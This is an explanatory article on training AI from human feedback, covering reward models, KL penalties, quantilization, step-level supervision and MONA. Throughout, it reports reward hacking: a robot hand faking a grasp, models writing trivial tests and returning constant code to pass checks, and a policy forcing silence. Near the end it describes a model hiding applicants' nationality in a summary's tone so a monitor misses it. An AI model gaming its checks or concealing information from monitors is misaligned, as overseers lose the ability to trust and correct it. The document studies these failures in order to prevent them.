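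When Ibarz and colleagues used human contractors instead of a program to judge clips, the results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors sometimes preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This had helped in Enduro in 2017, but here it created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the policy kept repeating the promising-looking move and made no progress.

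Feedback also has to arrive in time. In the 2017 experiments, people made fewer comparisons per step as training went on, about half as many once it had run for twice as long. This put most of the effort into the period when the policy was changing fastest, but a loophole that appeared late would get less attention.

### A better target, but the same search

Comparisons gave the learner a better goal, but it still had to learn how to achieve it. Nobody showed Hopper how to bend its joints to get off the ground; the learning algorithm learned that over 70 simulated hours. Ibarz and colleagues' policies scored above human level in Pong and Enduro, which they could not have done by copying people perfectly.

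The method did not shorten the planning horizon either. The Atari policies used a discount factor of 0.99, so training could credit a move for rewards that came well over 25 steps later, which was the length of the clips that people judged. But people had a chance to notice when a policy took an unexpected route, and to object to it.

Whether they would notice depends on what the clip shows. In two seconds of CoastRunners, a contractor might see one boat hitting a target in the lagoon and another crossing open water towards the finish. If asked only where better things happened, the contractor could easily choose the first. A longer clip, or an instruction that the aim was to finish the race, would make the right answer clearer. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame of video, so they used the shortest clips that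 people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

The learner can also produce behaviour that only looks right. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the object.

### From video clips to text

A good summary, like a backflip, is easier to recognise than to define. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People read a passage and picked the best of four continuations or summaries. When the goal was a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, people preferred the model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original at least 86 per cent of the time.

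The timing of feedback mattered here too, but only for the harder task, summarising posts from the website Reddit. People preferred the model trained with continuing feedback 71 per cent of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on feedback about the original model's writing. The model without continuing feedback often gave inaccurate summaries. Timing made no difference for the style tasks, perhaps because they needed so little data.

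Continuous feedback is hard to organise because people must be available whenever training requires new judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) instead sent labellers large batches of summaries and retrained the models between batches. They also trained the labellers more carefully, because the earlier team's labellers had preferred summaries that the researchers considered poor. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

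Training on human comparisons worked much better than imitation alone. In 61 per cent of cases, people preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those written by Reddit users. For a model ten times larger that had learned only from the Reddit summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, and when the researchers corrected for length, the preference for the models trained on comparisons over the human summaries fell by about 5 percentage points.

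In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from summaries to instructions of almost any kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, which the researchers made from the language model GPT-3 in three steps. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they trained the policy to score highly on the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, with a penalty for moving too far from the policy learned in the first step.

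The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

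Contractors who had not contributed to the training showed about the same preference, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular labellers. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

Other companies took up the approach. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes how annotators chose the more helpful or safer of two answers. As Meta collected more choices, its reward models improved, and it used them to train better versions of its chat model.

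Over these years, people compared more and more behaviour, but less of it came from the policy as it currently stood.

| Work | What people compared | Amount of feedback | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Clips of robots and games | 700 to 5,500 comparisons per task | The current policy, throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | 60,000 comparisons | The current policy, throughout training |
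| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | About 65,000 comparisons | Batches from current and earlier policies, and from people |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to instructions | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Mostly policies trained only by imitation |

InstructGPT still worked well. Unlike the Pong player, its policy was already skilled when training began, so the early comparisons probably covered more of its later behaviour. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy also helped keep its behaviour close to what those comparisons covered.

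Later comparisons of training methods still favour fresh feedback. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on a fixed set of human choices. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that methods which sample from the current policy clearly beat these fixed-data methods. The paper's experiments suggest that neither the quality of the data nor the limited range of behaviour it covers fully explains the gap, although limited coverage fits the Pong result. The policies trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but worse at writing good answers.

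According to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), methods that use fresh samples and methods that use fixed data can both push a policy further from its starting point without improving it, or even while making it worse, though the problem is worse with fixed data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two main challenges in collecting comparisons: they need to be of the current model's own output, and collecting them is costly and difficult.

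### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers still use comparisons, but as one stage among several. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes three main ways to train a language model after it has learned to predict text: imitating good examples, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. InstructGPT's three steps were the standard method in 2022 and 2023. Since DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning has been central to this training.

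Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this later training rose from 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026. The estimate covers every kind of later training and does not measure how much involves human judgement.

For reasoning, coding and tool use, the reward now usually comes from checking the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for such systems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that their developers often skip preference training entirely. It explains that preferences shape a model's taste well but its correctness poorly, because a reward model can be fooled. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason. A program could check every task in Mellum 2's training set, so its developers saw no need for a reward model whose errors might overwhelm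 the useful signal.

The change has reached the companies that supply the labels. Scale AI provided the human judgements for Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that by February 2026 more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of that work is building practice environments, such as imitation banking websites, where models learn to complete tasks.

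Preferences remain important for judging qualities that no program can check, such as tact or clarity. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) still calls RLHF the main way to align language models with what people want. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in its reinforcement learning, but does not state how much was used or how much of it came from people. Some developers now have other language models make the comparisons.

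A project can even have an RLHF stage without collecting any new human judgements. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends with such a stage, which takes 75,815 prompts from an older public collection of human comparisons but ignores the choices people made. A ready-made reward model scores the policy's new answers. Without new judgements, nobody corrected that reward model as the policy changed. In this respect, the stage is closer to Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models than to the cycle that taught Hopper to backflip.

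## Does staying close to human behaviour prevent surprises?

Comparisons give a learner a better target but don't narrow the range of behaviour it searches. Developers can also narrow that range by having the system act mostly as people would. People know roughly how other people race boats or write code, so such a system should behave in familiar ways. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), a theoretical paper, describes this in terms of probability. If a demonstrator would hardly ever cause some event, a good imitator should hardly ever cause it either. This holds only if the world responds to the imitator as it would to the demonstrator.

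### Copying demonstrations

In the simplest method, imitation learning, people perform the task while software records what they see and do. A model then learns to predict their actions. InstructGPT's training began this way.

A system's actions affect what it sees next. A system that has learned to imitate expert boat pilots will seldom go wrong on the experts' usual course. But if it drifts towards the rocks, it may have no example to follow, because the experts never went there. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further off course.

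Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let T be the number of steps in the task, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the total expected cost. Let ε be the chance that the imitator departs from the expert's choice in a situation that the expert would reach. Then:

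J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Suppose an imitator makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps. If it could recover from each mistake immediately, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a run of 100 steps. If it can't recover from its first mistake and every later step is also wrong, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps almost quadruples that average, to about 18.8. The formula's upper limits for these two runs are 10 and 40.

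Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first imitates the expert, then acts for itself. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on all the examples collected so far. After a few rounds, the examples include how to steer a boat away from nearby rocks. Continuing to collect human comparisons during training helped the Pong player for a similar reason.

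With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, T, but if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a learner that can closely match the expert across all the situations collected.

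Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a kart-racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. DAgger did better than earlier methods in both games.

### Using demonstrations to find a goal

A policy that copies a demonstrator perfectly will do no better than the demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to overcome this limit by working out what the demonstrator was aiming for. The software looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated actions sensible, then trains a policy on it. That policy could find a faster route to the finish than any demonstrator took. But many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. For example, expert play in CoinRun's training levels would fit a reward for running right as well as a reward for reaching the coin. The policy also no longer has to stay close to the demonstrations,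 so it can exploit any error in the inferred reward. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites tests from 2018 in which leading methods failed on Atari games even with near-optimal demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in nine Atari games. An expert game tester recorded a few episodes of each game. The policy learned to imitate these episodes before it trained on the reward model, and they stayed in its training data throughout.

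About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the method combining demonstrations and comparisons to beat pure imitation in seven games. Demonstrations helped most in games where a learner seldom finds reward by chance, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Qbert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

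The tester who provided the examples was relatively poor at Enduro, and those examples made the policy worse. In Breakout, the tester did not use the trick of tunnelling behind the wall, so labels that automatically favoured the tester's play lowered the score.

Demonstrations helped most in a group of games that included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but new policies still exploited the frozen reward models in these three. The demonstrations had helped the original policies find the right parts of the game, but had not made the reward models safe to use once people stopped correcting them.

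### The KL penalty

RLHF for language models usually relies instead on a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this penalty as a guard against errors in the reward model.

The penalty uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the new policy's probability of behaviour y, π_ref(y) is the reference policy's, and the sum runs over all behaviours. The result, measured in units called nats, is zero if the policies are identical. It is large if the new policy often does things the reference policy seldom does, and infinite if it does anything the reference policy never does. For a language model, the software calculates the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word), but the reward model usually gives a score only at the end of the answer.

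Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, there is nothing to gain by shifting a little probability from one behaviour to another. This is true when r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) has the same value for every behaviour, where r(y) is the reward. Rearranging gives:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The best policy therefore multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends thinking of the method as training towards this mixture of behaviours rather than as maximising reward with a penalty attached.

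In the invented boat race, circling in the lagoon scored 720 and finishing scored 600. Suppose the reference policy, learned from human players, circles once in 1,000 races and otherwise finishes. The penalty's strength then determines how often the best policy circles:

| β | Factor by which the odds of circling rise | Chance of circling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 55 | 5.2% |
| 20 | 403 | 29% |
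| 10 | 162,755 | 99.4% |

The change is so steep because a policy that always circled would have a KL divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9. Circling gains 120 points, but the penalty would be 414 points with β at 60 and only 69 points with β at 10.

The same arithmetic applies to welcome surprises. A move as rare among people as AlphaGo's Move 37 would need just as large an advantage in reward to become common.

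Developers have reason to prefer KL divergence to simpler measures such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would let a policy spend 1 per cent of its time on something the reference policy never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, which designers have most reason to fear when the reward is faulty.

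### Choosing at random from the better human-like actions

The KL penalty works only while the reward advantage is modest. If the boat learned to lap the lagoon in 2.4 seconds, circling would score 1,200, and even with β at 60 the best policy would circle in about 96 per cent of races. A method called quantilization sets a limit that does not depend on the size of the reward.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a range of actions, which designers might weight by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction, q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth.

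The quantilizer only discards actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If a person circles in 0.1 per cent of races, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that person's behaviour circles in at most 1 per cent, whether circling is worth 720 points or a million. Expected harm also rises at most tenfold. With q at 0.01 the limit on circling is 10 per cent, and with q at 0.001 it is 100 per cent, which gives no protection.

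A designer must also apply the method to whole plans. Suppose people make each of the six turns into the lagoon one time in ten, as the exploring learner did. A 0.1-quantilizer choosing among whole routes would then complete the sequence at most once in 100,000 attempts, which is ten times as often as people do. But if it chose each turn separately, it could make all six every time. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

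*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares the guarantees that different methods offer, which depend on how the proxy reward is wrong. Quantilization has the best guarantee if the proxy can overestimate performance by any amount but underestimate it only to a limited extent, and if the demonstrators avoid most of the harm that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy can underestimate performance without limit, imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee. If it can err without limit in both directions, only imitation has one. Carey adds that methods which simply sum an imitation score and a reward score, including the algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues built on, can suffer unlimited losses from a faulty reward.

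Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a version of the Hopper robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a policy trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the policy could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than reward-maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with Hopper, when they copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a limited sample of human play, and they only approximated the policy the theorem describes.

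In a related method called best-of-n, developers draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. But as n grows, the chosen answer is increasingly likely to be one whose score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", beyond which the measured reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The paper's softer version of best-of-n picks at random among the candidates, with better chances for those with higher scores.

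*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied this softer selection to robot-control models, drawing 75 candidates each time. Without selection, the models completed tasks safely 43.8 per cent of the time. The better soft settings added about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain because it was close to choosing at random. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that differ from the reference policy's usual output, on the grounds that reward models are least reliable there.

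### When the reference policy is only a guess about people

All these guarantees are relative to a model trained to predict human behaviour, because developers cannot calculate exactly how likely a person is to take an action. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to such a model may not keep a capable system close to how people actually behave.

Suppose people never take some action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because there is too little training data to rule it out. A policy that copies the predictor exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the predictor but an infinite divergence from human behaviour. Training the predictor on human examples doesn't prevent this, because it heavily penalises giving zero probability to something people do, but only lightly penalises giving a small probability to something they never do.

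The argument is about unfamiliar situations. Two hypotheses about the people a predictor has observed fit all the past data equally well. One is that they carry on as usual whatever happens. The other is that they carry on as usual until some event that has never occurred before, and then do whatever maximises a certain reward. A careful predictor therefore assigns some probability to the second hypothesis. If it gives more weight to simpler explanations, that probability is higher when the event and the reward are simple to describe.

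A system trained by reward can exploit this. Once the event occurs, the system incurs a single KL penalty for switching to the reward-maximising behaviour, and almost none for continuing it. Cohen and colleagues proved an upper limit on this penalty that depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and on the level of reward the system aims for. The limit does not depend directly on the amount of training data or on how long the behaviour lasts. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but their number falls extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

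The theorem assumes an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation. Nobody can build one, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model supplied the reward by rating how positive the student's replies sounded. They also used Mixtral as the reference policy and gave each conversation a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

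The trained teacher often stopped speaking, and the student then tended to give empty replies too. The rating model scored these as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget early in the conversation to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though the same budget had to cover more text.

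With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's remarks with silence, so the policy had probably moved much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated Mixtral's original conversations better than those of the 10-nat policies about 85 per cent of the time, and better than those of the 20-nat policies about 89 per cent of the time.

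The experiment shows that a policy can use a small budget to push a predictor into a simple, unhelpful pattern. It does not confirm that reward-maximising strategies are generally simple, and the silence was a poor result rather than a dangerous one.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the human demonstrator. If the models disagreed, these probabilities would add up to less than one, and the remainder would be the probability that the system asks a person for help. Under the theory's assumptions, a system that stays close to this reference is at least as close to the real demonstrator, and its requests for help should become rare over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version for a large language model, and the policy's caution could also rule out useful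 behaviour that people would never have thought of.

### When a few rewards are wildly wrong

A KL penalty can fail even with a perfect model of human behaviour if the reward contains rare but enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve or similar distribution.

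If a reward model overrates one answer in a trillion by a million points, a policy that gives such an answer once in 100,000 attempts gains 10 points on average. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is less than 0.0002, because the two behave the same way nearly all the time. The policy earns a much higher reward, but its answers are no better.

If the errors were light-tailed, an overrating of a million points would be far rarer, with a probability of, say, exp(−1,000,000). Giving such answers just as often would then require a KL divergence of about 10, so a penalty could outweigh the gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have arbitrarily high measured reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet are no more useful than the reference policy. With light-tailed errors that are unrelated to true quality, true quality in their model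 grows without limit as the penalty is weakened.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, both for random text and for text written by a language model, although one test was ambiguous. A search for highly rated nonsense found text so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. This suggests that the extreme failure was unlikely with those models. But they think that errors in real reward models are probably related to true quality, so their reassuring result, which assumes the two are independent, may not apply. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

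Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents the catastrophic version of this problem. A coding test that scores each answer 0 or 1 cannot overrate one by a million points, but it can still give full marks to an answer that cheats.

### When people's own behaviour is the problem

Staying close to human behaviour also preserves its faults. If 5 per cent of demonstrators fake their results and faking scores well, a 0.1-quantilizer could fake its results half the time. The guarantee limits how much worse the system is than the demonstrators, so it is useful only if they seldom do serious harm.

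The KL penalty has a similar weakness with pass-or-fail rewards. A correct solution and a cheat that passes the tests both earn a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The penalty can limit how often the policy passes, but it doesn't change the share of passing answers that are cheats. If one in 20 of the reference policy's passing answers to a problem is a cheat, the same is true of the best policy, whatever the value of β.

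Actual training can raise the share of cheats among the answers that pass a check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training on pass-or-fail checks and shows that this share can grow as reward rises, and that a larger share can itself speed up the growth. It also proves that no correction based only on the checker's verdicts, including a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, can guarantee fewer cheats without sacrificing correct answers, because the training record would be the same if the correct passing answers and the cheats were swapped. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the passing answers by other means.

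Developers can also improve the reference policy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat from examples in its imitation data. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. Removing examples of cheating did not help in Anthropic's 2025 study, so whether this works may depend on how the model learned to cheat. Someone also has to find the bad examples before training.

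### Is the penalty still used?

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a common addition to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that the main algorithm, which DeepSeek used to train R1, includes one, but also cites recent work that drops the penalty as too restrictive for long chains of reasoning. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also drops it, setting the penalty's weight, β, to zero.

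Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, as in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This prevents sudden changes that could make the model forget how to reason, but it does not limit the total change. In the invented race, a boat trained with β at 60 would circle 0.7 per cent of the time after one full round of training. If each new round used the previous round's policy as its reference, the figure would be 5.2 per cent after two rounds and 99.4 per cent after six, the same as after one round with β at 10.

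Even a penalty that appears in the code may do nothing to keep a model near its reference policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines one way of coding the penalty that has zero average effect on training. In tests with Qwen and Llama models, this version made several runs unstable, and the stable runs performed much like those with no penalty. A published value of β is therefore weak evidence that a model stayed near its reference policy. Figures for how far leading reasoning models have moved from their reference policies are hard to find.

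A working penalty has not always prevented cheating. Golechha and colleagues trained models with one, and the models still learned to hack.

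## Is it safer to judge each step than to reward the result?

Outcome reward gives a program full reward for passing its tests even if it disabled them, and a KL penalty discourages unfamiliar methods whether they are good or bad. An overseer could instead reward each step according to whether it was sensible.

### Approval in place of goals

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on human comparisons, proposed this in 2014 under the name "approval-directed agents". His later essay *Abstract approval-direction*, on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the rule that the agent should choose the action its human operator would, on reflection, rate most highly. *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, contrasts this with a goal-directed machine, which pursues objectives of its own.

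Christiano expected approval to keep most of the benefits of goal-directed behaviour while being easier to define and more tolerant of mistakes. An overseer who judges actions has to assess only the next one, whereas judging outcomes in principle means assessing everything that follows from an action, including effects the overseer will never see. Judging each action also lets the overseer correct the system if it starts to go wrong. But the overseer needs to know what the system knows. In CoastRunners, an overseer who couldn't see that a harmless-looking turn led to the lagoon might approve it.

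### Marking the working in mathematics

Researchers used maths problems to compare the two kinds of reward because a solution has both an answer and written working. Suppose a class has 16 pupils, half of them leave and 4 new ones join. A model that writes "16 − 4 = 12" gets the right answer by the wrong method. Outcome supervision marks this as correct because it checks only the answer, whereas process supervision checks each step and marks this one as wrong.

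*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school arithmetic problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled the steps before the first major mistake correct and the rest incorrect. This gave them 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, which they used to train a reward model to judge steps. They trained other reward models only on whether each solution's final answer was right.

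In every case, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. The last column below shows how many solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step.

| How the model was trained | How it selected a solution | Wrong final answer | Right answer but a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
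| Reward for right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from an answer-trained reward model | Answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then reward for right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then reward for correct steps | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When models were rewarded only for right answers, at least one in eight of their correct answers had faulty working. Starting from human-written solutions reduced these errors as much as step labels did, provided that a reward model selected the answer. Even a reward model trained only on final answers helped considerably, because its predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the answers it had learned from. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it might be peculiar to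 their dataset. The error rates are also uncertain. The 12.4 per cent figure would be 2.1 per cent if it counted only mistakes that both raters found, and 22.8 per cent if it counted mistakes that either found.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. People marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that reached the wrong answer but were rated highly by the current reward model, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

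The finished model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98 per cent each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them falls to 30 per cent the score drops to 0.25, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer to 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, the step-trained model's choices were right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an answer-trained model and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

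The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label differed. Step labels again gave better results, at every amount of data. But the researchers used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, and did not train the model that wrote them. Their results show that step labels produce a better reward model, but not how a model would behave if it were trained to maximise that reward model's scores.

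### Foresight from the overseer

Rewarding good steps does not by itself prevent reward hacking. If training still adds up rewards over the whole task, it favours a policy whose steps all look acceptable and lead to a high final score, however the policy gets that score. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed changing both how training assigns credit and what the overseer judges.

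Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with later rewards as well as its own. MONA drops the later rewards and adds a forecast:

credit for step i = rᵢ + aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the step's own reward, and aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The learner still carries out the whole task. Afterwards the software splits the record into single steps, adds aᵢ to each step's reward and updates the policy as though the task had ended at that step.

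The later result of a plan therefore doesn't reinforce the steps that led to it. A robot can still learn to fetch a key before it goes to a locked door, because an overseer can see why the key will be useful and approve of fetching it. But if the learner stumbles on a first step that makes cheating possible later, the benefit of cheating doesn't reinforce that step. The step goes unreinforced as long as the overseer sees no particular merit in it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise that it enables cheating.

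The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, which no single step can accomplish. They prove, in a formal model of incentives, that a learner trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the present approval, for example by making a step look better than it is.

### One task under both kinds of training

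In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model marked the tests only on whether each was valid and correct, and nobody checked whether they covered the problem. The mark for the tests counted a tenth as much as the code's score.

Suppose the problem is to sort a list of numbers, and that the learner's sorting code still has bugs, so it passes six out of ten varied tests. The learner could instead write the same test ten times, using a list that is already in order. Code that returns the list unchanged would pass all ten. With these invented scores and no discounting, the first step earns:

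| First step | Mark for the tests | Score for the code | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ten copies of one easy test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training reinforces the copies, but MONA gives the learner no reason to prefer them. When the varied tests are in place, the second step gets the most reward by sorting the list properly. If the overseer rated the copies slightly worse, at 0.05, MONA would train the learner to avoid them. Ordinary training would still favour them, with a total reward of 1.05 against 0.7 for the varied tests.

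Ordinary training would favour returning the list unchanged even if the learner could sort perfectly. The experiment included a penalty of 0.002 for each character of code, and the code that returns the list unchanged is eight characters shorter than the code that sorts it, which gives it an advantage of 0.016.

Farquhar and colleagues observed this behaviour. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, which already solved such problems too well to improve, so they told it that it was a bad programmer. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was writing ten copies of a sorted list and returning its input. Later it settled on code that returned a constant, while the MONA model sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. Both models had tried the exploit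 during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

The second experiment tested whether a model would pass on information without a monitor detecting it. The model first summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers set up the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality (Welsh applicants accepted, English ones rejected) but matched the applicant's finances only 70 per cent of the time. Each right decision scored 1 and each wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

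The model trained in the ordinary way beat that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it described her job as stable and her finances as sound. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", the summary emphasised how little money she had left. Swapping the nationalities sharply lowered the model's score, which confirms that it was using them. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made little difference.

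The monitor had less to do with this than one would expect from the experiment's design. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the model still hid the information in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information to its own later step, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused this.

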